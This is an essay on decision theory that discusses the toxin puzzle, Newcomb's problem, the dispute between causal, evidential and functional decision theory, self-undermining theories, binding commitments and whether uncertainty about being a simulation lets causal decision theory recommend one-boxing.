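Gauthier says that you should drink the toxin. His restriction allows this, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Suppose the billionaire would also pay if, just before midnight, someone tied you to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and a time lock would release the toxin in the morning. Gauthier expects everyone to agree that this would be worth a miserable night. Surely, he argues, it is then rational simply to decide to drink, which gets you the same money without being tied up.

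The couch example shows that it is rational to *arrange* to swallow the toxin. Gauthier's critics can accept this, just as they accept that it can be rational to install a doomsday machine. But someone tied to a couch makes no choice in the morning, so the example doesn't show that a person who is free to refuse should drink.

In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy (2009) rejects two arguments for the transfer principle for intentions. According to this principle, if it is rational to intend to do something in circumstances you foresee, and those circumstances come about, then it is rational to do it, whatever you prefer by then.

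One of them treats the intention as a promise to yourself, which you are obliged to keep. Levy answers that you made this promise only for your own benefit, so it creates no moral obligation. If it creates a practical obligation, the purpose of that obligation is to serve your interests, and by the afternoon not drinking from the vial serves them better.

In the other argument, Gauthier compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking is better for you than doing neither. It would be better still to intend to drink and then change your mind, but you can't plan to do that. Levy accepts that the course that includes drinking is the best one you can plan, but he denies that every act within it must therefore be rational. Gauthier judges a course by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course, and Levy thinks he should judge drinking the same way, by comparing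 its outcome with that of not drinking.

This last step is weaker than Levy suggests, because Gauthier explicitly denies that acts have their own standard of rationality, and Levy's appeal to parity more or less assumes that they do. But Levy is right that Gauthier needs a further premise, because the best available plan can still include an act that the agent has no reason to perform when the time comes.

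### What the principle needs

In ordinary cases, the transfer principle holds because a disposition is good only when it leads to good acts. To see where it can fail, we can divide what a disposition is worth to the agent into two parts:

$$V(d) = R(d) + A(d)$$

*R(d)* is what she gains because others detect or predict the disposition and respond to it, and *A(d)* is the value of the acts it leads her to perform. If *R* is the same for every disposition, the best disposition is the one with the highest *A*, and acting on it is rational by any standard. In the toxin puzzle, *R* is $1 million for one disposition and zero for the other, but *A* is lower for the disposition that gets the money. The transfer principle is true in such cases only if *R* counts in favour of the act.

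Gauthier argued that a good disposition must make the resulting act rational. The philosopher David Lewis had said that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate, and Gauthier objected that one can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. A person can accept that things should be arranged so that she will act in a certain way, and still think the act irrational.

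Nor can Gauthier rely on the fact that people who believed his theory would do better. At first he argued that the ordinary theory of self-interest itself tells us to adopt his, since we would benefit from doing so. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection to this. If the ordinary theory is true, then Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it tells us to believe. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards certain beliefs about rationality, and he conceded that it could then be rational to hold false ones. Parfit supposes that this demon rewards people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The belief would pay, and it would still be false. (Parfit's wider claim, that a true theory may tell people to stop believing it, is a separate issue.)

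Defenders of the transfer principle therefore need a reason, other than usefulness, for an agent to judge her act from the standpoint she occupied before others responded to her. One possible reason is that the act and the response are not really separate, so that in choosing the act she also settles what the response was. Some theories build the transfer principle into their formal rules on roughly this basis. This claim is implausible in the toxin puzzle, because the scanner detects only what the agent intends at midnight and the billionaire pays even if she later changes her mind. It is more plausible in Newcomb's problem, where an accurate predictor has forecast the act itself. Someone could therefore refuse the toxin, reject the transfer principle as a general rule, and still take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

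## Can a correct theory advise against its own use?

Someone who rejects the transfer principle can build an agent that takes one box and still think its choice is irrational. If she accepts causal decision theory (CDT), she also has to accept that CDT recommended against installing CDT in the agent. Parfit thought that a correct theory could recommend against its own use in this way, but Pettigrew thinks that none could.

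### Pettigrew's argument step by step

Pettigrew supposes that some theory is both correct and self-undermining, and he derives a contradiction:

1. The theory is correct. In other words, the options it permits are exactly the ones that are rationally permissible for the agent.
2. The theory is self-undermining, so it forbids the agent to use it.
3. It is therefore impermissible for the agent to use the theory.
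4. It is never impermissible for an ideal agent to use a theory that gives only correct verdicts.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so a self-undermining theory can't be correct. The reasoning is valid, and step 1 only states what "correct" means. Pettigrew's formal results show that some theories, such as Buchak's, satisfy step 2. That leaves step 4, which we can call the *use premise*, open to dispute. Pettigrew supports it mainly by asking how it could be false.

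Pettigrew also gives a reason, independent of this argument, to care about the test. Philosophers often judge decision theories by intuition and reach a stalemate. Some find Allais's preferences obviously reasonable, others find the independence axiom obviously true, and the same person can be drawn to both. He looks for common ground in the idea that a decision theory is a guide to choosing means. If so, we can judge the theory itself as a means to the ends we already have.

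Philosophers usually do this by finding a series of choices in which a theory's followers are sure to lose out, like the two tennis bets that the cautious agent declined. Some philosophers are not persuaded by such examples because they treat the agent at two times as two separate selves, and two people who jointly miss out on something may each have chosen sensibly. This reply doesn't work against Pettigrew's test, which needs only one decision.

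But a theory can be true and still be bad to use if the harm comes from how others treat people who use it.

### When others respond to the procedure

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a world where people burn followers of functional decision theory (FDT) at the stake. If he lived there, he would hope that his child adopted another theory. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who makes FDT agents choose between bad and worse options but offers excellent options to agents that follow causal decision theory. An engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent there.

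Neither kind of persecution would show that FDT is false, because a persecutor could target the followers of any theory, including the correct one. Followers of the correct theory would then choose correctly from the options they had, but those options would be worse than everybody else's. Using the correct theory would therefore be a mistake, so the use premise is false as it stands.

We can repair the use premise by separating two parts of a disposition's value: what the agent gains from other people's responses to it (*R*) and the value of the acts it leads her to perform (*A*). In Pettigrew's tests, the utility of using a theory is the utility of the option it picks, so *R* plays no part. This suggests a narrower premise: it is never impermissible to use a correct theory *if using it makes no difference except through the options it selects*. The persecutors are not a counterexample to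 this version.

Whether it applies to Newcomb's problem depends on how we do the accounts. This is how a causal designer sees them before a prediction that is 99% reliable:

| Program | Expected money in the opaque box (*R*) | Gained by taking the transparent box (*A*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-boxer | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One-boxer | $990,000 | $0 | $990,000 |

She installs the one-boxer because of *R* but thinks two-boxing is the rational act because of *A*. For her, the million is a response to the program, much like the persecutor's punishment, so the narrower premise doesn't apply and the argument doesn't work against CDT.

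Unlike followers of CDT, followers of EDT and FDT count the money in the opaque box towards the value of one-boxing, so for them the act itself is worth $990,000 and the procedure has no further effects. The narrower premise then applies, and CDT's failure to recommend itself looks like a result of its bad advice about the boxes. So Pettigrew's argument can't settle the dispute between CDT and its rivals, because we first have to decide what counts towards the value of an option, which is what they disagree about.

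Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to separate Newcomb's problem from cases where a persecutor punishes agents for following a particular theory. They called Newcomb's problem "fair" because the predictor cares only about what the agent does. MacAskill replies that it is a weak defence of FDT to say it does best in a class of problems nobody can define. Schwarz examines the definition Yudkowsky and Soares do offer, which lets the outcome depend only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in the problem at hand. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

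### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers make the same complaint more bluntly when they ask why causal decision theorists aren't rich if they are so rational. David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, used the question as the title of a 1981 paper. Everyone agrees before the experiment that one-boxers will end up far richer than two-boxers. A theory of rational choice is supposed to help people get what they want, so two-boxers' smaller winnings seem to count against causal decision theory.

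In 1978, Gibbard and Harper answered the objection that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. They argued that if someone good at predicting behaviour rewards predictable irrationality, irrational people will do well. A two-boxer can add that the opaque box was almost certainly empty when she chose, so she had no real chance of the million and took all the money there was.

Schwarz calls it standard lore among decision theorists that being irrational is sometimes an advantage, as when blackmailers leave someone alone because he would refuse to pay. He argues that whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on what we compare. If we put both in front of the same transparent boxes, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more, whether or not the other box holds $1 million. If we follow both over their lifetimes, FDT agents may do better because predictors and blackmailers put them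 in better situations. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of situations, however they came about, though he admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

A commenter on Schwarz's review objected that CDT agents practically never find themselves in front of a full box, so their success there shouldn't count for much. The objection is good if we are choosing what to build, because a designer has to care how often each situation will arise. It is weaker for an agent already standing in front of the boxes. Schwarz assumes fallible predictors, so the agent may be in the rare situation, and its rarity doesn't change what she can take.

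The fact that one-boxers end up rich is an excellent reason to give an agent the disposition to one-box. It shows that one-boxing is rational once the agent faces the boxes only if we also assume that we should judge an act by how people disposed to do it generally fare. Gibbard and Harper's reply that the million is a reward for irrationality also has a gap, since it assumes that one-boxing is irrational.

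### Failing by one's own standard

Parfit's defence of self-effacing theories relies on a distinction between two ways following a theory can backfire, which Fullhart (2023) sets out in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*. Every such theory gives people aims. The self-interest theory, for example, gives each person the aim that her own life go as well as possible. A theory is *indirectly* self-defeating if people who *try* to follow it achieve its aims less well than they would if they didn't try. It is *directly* self-defeating if people who *succeed* in following it achieve its aims less well than they would if they didn't succeed.

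The self-interest theory can be indirectly self-defeating for an egoist. Friendship and love are among the best things in life, but nobody who always puts herself first can have them. The theory therefore implies that an egoist should become less self-interested, and perhaps even stop believing the theory. Parfit did not think this makes the theory fail in its own terms, because its aim is a good life for her, and the advice promotes that aim.

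A causal agent in Newcomb's problem is in a similar position to the egoist. When she takes both boxes, she succeeds in following CDT and her act brings her an extra $1,000. She misses the million because the predictor knew what kind of agent she was. CDT's advice to become a one-boxer and its advice to take both boxes serve the same aim of getting her more money.

Strictly speaking, CDT isn't self-effacing here, because a designer can write a program that takes one box without giving it any beliefs about which choice is rational. CDT would recommend that she make the agent disbelieve CDT only if the predictor checked for beliefs, or if the agent couldn't believe the theory without acting on it. The second condition may well hold for humans.

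Satan's Apple is a harder case for CDT. Eve successfully follows CDT every time she accepts a piece, and she loses Eden because of her acts, not because of anyone's response to her character. CDT is therefore directly self-defeating here, and Parfit's defence doesn't cover the case because following the theory perfectly leads to the bad result.

Fullhart thinks even this need not refute a theory. One of his examples, adapted from Parfit, is a young Russian nobleman. At 20 he is a fervent left-winger, and he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be an equally fervent right-winger and able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each donation is the best choice by his preferences at the time. But the two cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both.

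A critic could call a theory inconsistent if it recommends each donation but ranks making both below making neither. Fullhart answers that these verdicts concern different sets of options. When the nobleman asks whether to donate at 20, what he will do at 60 is part of his circumstances. When he asks which combination of donations would be best, neither choice is taken as given. Fullhart calls these the Act Perspective and the Pattern Perspective. Similarly, Eve can be right to accept each piece, given what she does with the others, even though accepting all of them is a terrible pattern.

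The critic might then say that a theory with two verdicts can't guide action. Fullhart replies that only the Act Perspective should guide what we do. He imagines 100,000 people under a dictatorship that controls them with bracelets, which stop working for a few minutes. If everyone takes theirs off and revolts, the regime will fall. If anyone fails to join in, the regime will torture those who took theirs off for years and then execute them. The best pattern is for everyone to revolt. But they can't communicate, and each knows that somebody will lose their nerve, so each should leave the bracelet on. Fullhart compares the two perspectives to advisers who share your values, and you should listen to the other adviser if one ignores information that you have.

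The comparison works well for the dictatorship, where one citizen's courage gives her very little evidence about the courage of 99,999 others. It works less well for an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. That agent knows that the copy will make the same choice, and an adviser who leaves this out also seems to be ignoring something. Fullhart himself rejects cooperation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma on the grounds that the prisoners act independently. His argument shows that leading to a bad pattern doesn't by itself refute a theory, but it doesn't show that CDT holds the right things fixed.

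A follower of Buchak could use Fullhart's point about options to answer Pettigrew. Buchak's theory permits the follower to make a risky investment once she is able to invest, but forbids her to tell her broker in advance to make it. Choosing an investment and choosing an instruction are different choices, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other. Pettigrew gets a contradiction only by adding the use premise.

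Her position is even more awkward than the causal agent's. Nobody rewards or punishes her for the theory she uses, so even the narrower use premise applies to her. Between instructing the broker and investing for herself, she learns nothing about the company, only that she can invest. She would have to insist that this still matters because it rules out the other possibilities, which together had an 89% chance of happening.

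### A standard for acts or a method of choosing

The defence of CDT so far has assumed that a theory can set the standard for rational acts even if no one should use it to choose them. MacAskill explains this with chess. The only standard for winning is checkmating the opponent's king, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose, so good players use rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Many utilitarians likewise think that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but that people should mostly keep their promises and tell the truth without calculating. Philosophers call the standard a "criterion of rightness" and the method for choosing acts a "decision procedure".

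MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure would get an agent the most utility over its life, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. If so, treating them as rivals of FDT is odd. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. He is glad that he runs none of the three theories, because no brain could do their calculations at every moment. He thinks the procedure that designers should program into an AI would be messier than any of them and would depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power.

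MacAskill suggests letting CDT judge everything. Under "Global CDT", the right act, character, rule or procedure is the one with the highest causal expected utility. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can tell what sort of person you are and treat you accordingly. MacAskill doesn't think that this makes anything both rational and irrational, since the irrational act of cooperating is distinct from the rational disposition that leads to it.

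Gauthier would have objected that acts have no standard of their own. Global CDT gives them one, but a drawback is that someone with the right character will sometimes do the wrong thing, and so can't satisfy the theory's verdicts on both character and acts. Its verdicts on character also depend on when we ask, as Gauthier's did.

In November 2019, several people interested in AI safety argued online about whether these questions matter to programmers. One participant, who was sympathetic to CDT, did not think anyone should build AI systems that consistently act on it, and doubted that other supporters of CDT would want to. This writer said that academic philosophers ask what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers ask which algorithm it would be rational to build. The writer added that the academic theories would rarely disagree about the algorithm, because none of them typically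 recommends building a two-boxer. That is true if the predictor will read the program, but designers who follow CDT and those who follow EDT can disagree once the prediction has been made.

A supporter of FDT replied that it is one question, because what makes a decision good should be the same in a brain and in a machine, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. The supporter had three objections to CDT: it doesn't endorse itself, its followers must be able to modify themselves to do well by its standard, and they would replace it with a strange theory when simpler ones are available.

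The sympathiser conceded that CDT's failure to endorse itself is some evidence against it. But FDT and similar theories seemed to have a worse fault, because they sometimes recommend an act that the agent knows will make things worse, as MacAskill's example of a visible bomb is meant to show. The FDT supporter answered that having a general policy of never knowingly making things worse makes things worse. This is often true of policies, but a causal decision theorist can accept it and install a different policy, so it gives her no new reason to change her mind about acts.

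The sympathiser also pointed out that philosophers don't usually reject utilitarianism for being self-effacing. The comparison with CDT is fair, because both theories can advise against their own use even if the agent never makes a mistake. Utilitarians may avoid calculating because they make mistakes, but even one who never did would have to take into account that people distrust those who reason like utilitarians. Newcomb's predictor poses much the same problem for an agent who follows CDT.

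Someone else in the discussion suggested that there may be no correct standard. Perhaps no theory can have every feature we want, just as Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a certain list of reasonable conditions. In *Realism and rationality*, Garfinkel (2019) raises a related worry about people who deny that there are objective facts about what anyone should do. Their enthusiasm for research on the right decision theory might resemble an atheist's enthusiasm for theological debates. If they are right, no theory is correct in Pettigrew's sense and his argument doesn't apply, though a programmer would still have to decide what to write.

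The dispute was still going in July 2026, when an essay on LessWrong, a forum where much of the work on FDT has appeared, proposed reframing the forum's decision theory as "commitment theory". That label is a better fit for someone choosing a procedure than for someone already facing the boxes.

### Installing, advising and evaluating

A causal designer can do three things that people tend to run together. She can install a procedure, advise the agent when it has to choose, and evaluate what it did. In Newcomb's problem, CDT gives her these verdicts:

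| What she does | When | What she compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a procedure | before the prediction | one-boxing and two-boxing programs | install the one-boxer, for an expected gain of $979,000 |
| Advises the program | at the boxes | taking one box and taking both | take both, for a gain of $1,000 |
| Evaluates the act | after the choice | what the program did and what it could have done | one-boxing was irrational and cost $1,000 |

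She would contradict herself if she called the same option both permissible and impermissible, given the same alternatives and the same facts about what she could affect, but she never does. When she installs the program, she compares programs, and her choice affects the forecast. When she later evaluates the program's act, she considers only which boxes it should have taken, given what was in them.

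Suppose the program takes only the opaque box and finds the million. Its designer can be pleased with her design and still think the program should have taken the other $1,000. If it had malfunctioned and taken both boxes after the predictor expected it to take one, she would call that act rational, and she would have $1,001,000. She would also have a reason to repair the fault before the next predictor read the code.

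Advice causes more trouble if the program can telephone her from the boxes and will do whatever she tells it. Once the prediction has been made, CDT recommends that she tell it to take both. If the predictor foresaw the call, it treated the program as a two-boxer, so the program averages $11,000 despite her careful design. Before the prediction, she should therefore write a program that ignores her. She would pay up to $979,000 at that point to have the telephone line cut, and up to $1,000 after the prediction to have it reconnected.

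This still isn't a contradiction, because cutting the line has different effects at the two times. But she expects to give advice that she now wants the program to ignore, even though she doesn't expect to become less informed, less intelligent or less interested in money. An FDT designer avoids this problem because she would install one-boxing, advise it and approve of it afterwards. An evidential designer also avoids it, as long as nobody has looked inside the opaque box. With transparent boxes, though, she too would install one-boxing and then advise the program to take both boxes if it reported what it saw.

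An agent who follows causal decision theory and designs herself can't block her own later advice by cutting a telephone line. When she faces the boxes in Newcomb's problem, she will advise herself to take both, and she will follow that advice unless something stops her.

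## Keeping the agent's theory by commitment or by uncertainty about being simulated

Suppose that, before the predictor fills the opaque box, a locksmith offers to seal the transparent box so that she can never open it. CDT recommends that she accept, because the predictor will then almost certainly expect her to take only the opaque box, and she will collect $990,000 on average. She follows CDT throughout and doesn't need a different decision procedure. Some philosophers conclude that CDT was never at fault and that she did badly only because she had no way to commit herself. Others try to do without the locksmith by giving her a reason to doubt whether she is the real agent rather than a simulation.

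### The Binding Principle

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, the 2003 draft of their 2004 paper, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe six puzzles about decisions involving infinities. In the published version, as quoted by Meacham, they say that an agent isn't deficient just because she can't bind herself, and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". For example, Eve could keep her place in Eden if Satan let her commit in advance to eating a finite number of pieces of apple.

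Meacham generalises this as the Binding Principle, which says that a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. The 2004 paper doesn't state the principle, but its authors confirmed to him that they held it. Elga pointed out that it needs a restriction. A rule could tell people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Its absurd advice would go only to people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the rule for that reason. Meacham therefore suggests applying the principle only to rules whose advice depends solely on the agent's credences, utilities and available acts.

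The ability to bind oneself can mean having an extra option, like the locksmith's offer, that leads straight to the outcome a whole course of action would have produced. It can also mean having the willpower to always carry out one's plans.

Only the extra option helps someone who follows CDT. When she accepts the seal, she picks the best act available by CDT's standard, and at the boxes she has no choice left to make. Now give her willpower instead. She plans to take one box, the predictor leaves, and she can still take both. If she takes both, her plan has failed. If she takes one, she has stopped following CDT, so she is no longer an example of a causal agent who does well. (Meacham allows that someone might describe an iron will as an extra option, on the view that resolving to do something already settles that one will do it.)

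### Predictions made before the agent exists

If we accept the Binding Principle, some of the evidence against EDT disappears. An evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to one-boxing before looking into transparent boxes, and to backing the Yankees before hearing any announcement about her bets. She would then do as well as anyone. The Yankees case comes from Arntzenius, so the principle he defended with Elga and Hawthorne undercuts his later argument against EDT.

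CDT benefits less. If the predictor makes its forecast before a causal agent is born, she has no causal reason to commit to one box, even on her first day of life, so she usually ends up poor while an evidential agent gets the million. Meacham concludes that the Binding Principle strengthens the "why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT, because it deals with the cases in which evidential agents end up poor but not with this one, in which causal agents do.

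CDT still recommends itself to this agent, as it does to anyone who chooses after the prediction. The conflict is between her and anyone who could have influenced the prediction, such as a parent who chose her genes before the predictor examined them. She cannot resolve it with a binding option that she receives later.

### Death in Damascus

Meacham's main argument against the Binding Principle is a comparison with an older dispute. Gibbard and Harper described a man who can go to Aleppo or Damascus. He knows that Death keeps an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man will die tomorrow if the book names the city he is in.

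CDT gives him no stable advice. The more confident he is that he will go to Aleppo, the more he expects Death to be there, and the better Damascus looks. If he changes his mind, Aleppo looks better. Gibbard and Harper thought we should expect this, because any reason to think he will go to one city is a reason to prefer the other. He will still end up in one of them, so the instability may seem harmless.

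In Reed Richter's version, the man suffers for changing his mind. He starts in the desert, tired and thirsty, an hour's walk from each city. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still outside. After a few steps towards Aleppo he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back, and after a few steps towards Damascus he turns back again. He wanders for four extra hours and then hurries to the nearer city. Meacham adds that each step may be followed by involuntary steps in a random direction, so that being nearer to a city makes the man more likely to arrive there. This answers the objection that a man who foresees his own dithering wouldn't treat a few steps as evidence of where he will end up.

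Some defenders of CDT replied that the instability tends to disappear if the man can randomise, say by tossing a coin to choose the city. Meacham objects that this is a different problem. Instead of two options, the man has infinitely many, one for each way of dividing the probability between the cities. The new problem also assumes that Death can't predict the coin, though he predicts everything else about the man, and this raises the man's chance of survival from almost nil to 50%. Such a coin would help the man, but we don't excuse a theory's bad results on the grounds that an agent with extra abilities, such as omniscience, would avoid them.

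Meacham thinks binding is open to the same objection. When Eve can commit herself in advance, she faces a different problem with more options, and her success in that problem is no defence of what CDT tells her to do in the original one.

The Binding Principle may seem more plausible than it is because it resembles the idea that "ought" implies "can". It would be unfair to blame CDT for failing to save an agent who can't bind herself if no rule could save her, but some rules do. Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells the agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, and Gauthier's theory has a similar effect.

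This seems right for the agent without a locksmith. A causal decision theorist can still insist that each of Eve's choices was correct, but that defence rests on the choices themselves, and the missing option adds nothing to it. The option of binding matters more to a designer, who can often supply it. If she writes a program that follows CDT and can lock its own future choices, and makes sure it has the chance to do so before the predictor reads it, she gets her $990,000 without writing a one-boxer.

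### Commitments to one's past self

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Schmied tries to give everyone a binding option. He proposes that we commit now to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed ourselves to. He calls this "the great commitment" and thinks it is good almost by definition.

One of his examples is Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert with no money, and a near-perfect predictor finds you. He will drive you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 when you get there, but he can't make you pay then. CDT advises you not to pay, so if you follow it, he leaves you in the desert. If you have made the great commitment, you pay, though you may still think paying is irrational. Schmied says decision theory is about which choices are rational, whereas commitment theory is about how we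 should force our future selves to be irrational.

Schmied claims that this leads to the same behaviour as FDT without strange claims about influencing the past. He illustrates this by adapting MacAskill's bomb case. You can see a live bomb in the left-hand box, and the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter. The predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and it makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. Someone who had to commit beforehand might choose the left-hand box, since this almost guarantees that there will be no bomb and no glitter to clean up. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box even when you can see the bomb. Schmied's committed agent also takes it, out of loyalty to her past self, and burns to death. He admits that this is still counterintuitive but hopes it is at least imaginable.

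The great commitment isn't as obviously good as he suggests. A causal agent has no reason to extend it to predictions already made, so she should adopt the successor of CDT instead. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves precisely enough for the difference to show. That is reasonable for people, but someone else may have a program's original source code, as in Retro Blackmail.

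The exact scope of the commitment is also unclear, and Schmied leaves it to later research. One reader wondered whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 out of $10 in every Ultimatum Game.

The proposal also doesn't fully preserve the agent's theory. Schmied describes the commitment as a psychological change, like telling yourself to get up early and then doing it. In Meacham's terms this sounds like willpower, and a person who pays the driver through willpower isn't following CDT when she pays. She keeps CDT only as the standard by which she judges her payment irrational. She is like the designer who rejects the transfer principle, except that she is also the agent.

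A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei thought that this gives away too much. Wei saw the meaning of "rational" as part of the question of what we should do, and considered that question more important than making FDT's advice palatable. Wei asked why we should agree to force ourselves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, on which we should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that it can help to discuss smaller claims first, and that we could instead say that rationality has two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Wei worried that such a compromise would win converts in the short run and cause confusion later. Schmied himself doesn't think the reframing works in the end. He believes that anyone who tries to justify taking the box with the bomb will have to make metaphysical claims after all.

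Wei's objection is a good one against anyone who offers commitment theory as a compromise between FDT and causal decision theory. Defenders of FDT think that paying the driver is rational, and they would have to drop that claim in exchange for agreement about behaviour. A causal decision theorist would give up much less, since she already thought that useful commitments could lead to irrational acts.

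### The agent who may be a simulation

Another reader of the essay said the only argument for taking the box with the bomb that made any sense to him was that you should assume you are a simulation the predictor is running to find out what the real you would do.

Several writers have used this idea to argue that CDT recommends one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a perfect simulation of the agent, who has the same experiences in the simulation as in real life. She can't tell which of the two she is, so she gives each possibility a credence of 50%. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

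$$0.5 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times \$1{,}000 = \$499{,}500$$

One-boxing has the higher causal expected utility as long as the agent's credence that she is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001. This holds only if she cares about the money that the real agent will collect, because the simulation will never spend any.

This goes further than binding, because she needs no locksmith or willpower to take one box. She follows CDT when she chooses, and only her beliefs about who she is have changed. If the argument works, a causal designer who wants a one-boxer can write a program that follows CDT, and it will take one box by itself.

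### Dividing credence among copies

If the predictor is less reliable, it is harder to say what she should believe. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. We can imagine that it tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, it fills the opaque box at random. If tails, it simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. She therefore makes one decision after heads, in real life, and two after tails, one in the simulation and one in real life.

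This is like the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss, and philosophers disagree about how confident she should be on waking that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" say that she has learned nothing about the coin, so heads and tails remain equally likely. On their view, the agent here should have a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation. "Thirders" give equal credence to each of the three positions the agent might be in, so the credence in being the simulation is 1/3.

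With the usual prizes, both views favour one-boxing. They can disagree if we raise the amount in the transparent box to $400,000. Before the prediction, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. At the boxes, the causal advantage of one-boxing is:

- for a halfer, 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000
- for a thirder, 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $66,667

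The halfer takes both boxes, although one-boxing was the better policy, while the thirder takes only one. The thirder makes 1.5 decisions on average, and 1.5 × $66,667 is $100,000, the difference between the two policies.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. They considered agents who may face the same choice more than once without being able to tell the occasions apart. If such an agent divides her credence as thirders do, CDT always permits the policy that is best in advance.

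### How far the result extends

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the result still holds when the predictors and lookalikes aren't exact copies of the agent. They describe each one with a function that takes the agent's policy, such as her probability of taking one box, and gives the probability of what the predictor or lookalike does. What they can prove depends on the shape of the function.

| Shape of the function | Result |
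|---|---|
| A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients | A fixed number of simulations reproduces the function exactly, and CDT permits the best policy |
| Continuous (a small change in her policy never causes a jump) | Simulations can approximate the function as closely as we like, and CDT permits policies that get closer and closer to the best ones |
| Differentiable (it has a definite slope everywhere) | CDT permits the best policy if she has suitable credences, with no need to suppose that anyone runs simulations |
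| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable credences make CDT permit the best policy |

An agent's credences count as reasonable here if they meet two conditions. First, if an exact copy of her has some chance of existing, she must give some credence to being that copy and think her choice makes the copy more likely to choose the same way. Second, she must give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

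Even where the method works, CDT only *permits* the best policy. It permits a policy if the agent can't do better by acting differently now, assuming that she follows the policy everywhere else. Bad policies can pass this test too. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, and a drug makes her forget the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, copying the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation.

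CDT then permits three policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| about 0.88 | 2.19, the highest possible |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68, the lowest possible |

The worst policy passes because, if Dorothea expects to follow it, cooperating and defecting look equally good to her. A designer who wanted the best policy would have to add something to CDT that selects it, and Dorothea's uncertainty about who she is doesn't help her select it.

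The results also assume that the agent and her copies can randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with a game in which she may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If she and the simulation can toss separate coins, she should pick a box at random, which earns her 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. If they can't, any box she picks will be empty, so the best policy is to keep her dollar. Under CDT, however, she pays if she thinks she might be the real agent, because whatever she thinks the simulation did, at least one box has a 50% chance or better of holding the $3. She therefore loses $1. As in Death in Damascus, a causal agent is safe only if she has a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee.

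### Predictors that don't simulate

Many predictors don't run anything that could plausibly have experiences. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the prediction, on the grounds that whether something counts as her should depend only on how it behaves or functions. A forecast that always matches her choice would then be a kind of copy of her.

This is much harder to believe than the original argument. Suppose two twins play a Prisoner's Dilemma in shoes of different colours, and each can see her own shoes. Each then knows which twin she is, and if she gives no credence to being the other, CDT recommends defecting. The method can recommend cooperation only if it lets her give credence to being someone who sees different shoes from the ones she sees. Cooper and colleagues allow this deliberately, because they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies.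 A causal decision theorist may reasonably reply that she wants her beliefs to fit her evidence, which includes the colour of her shoes.

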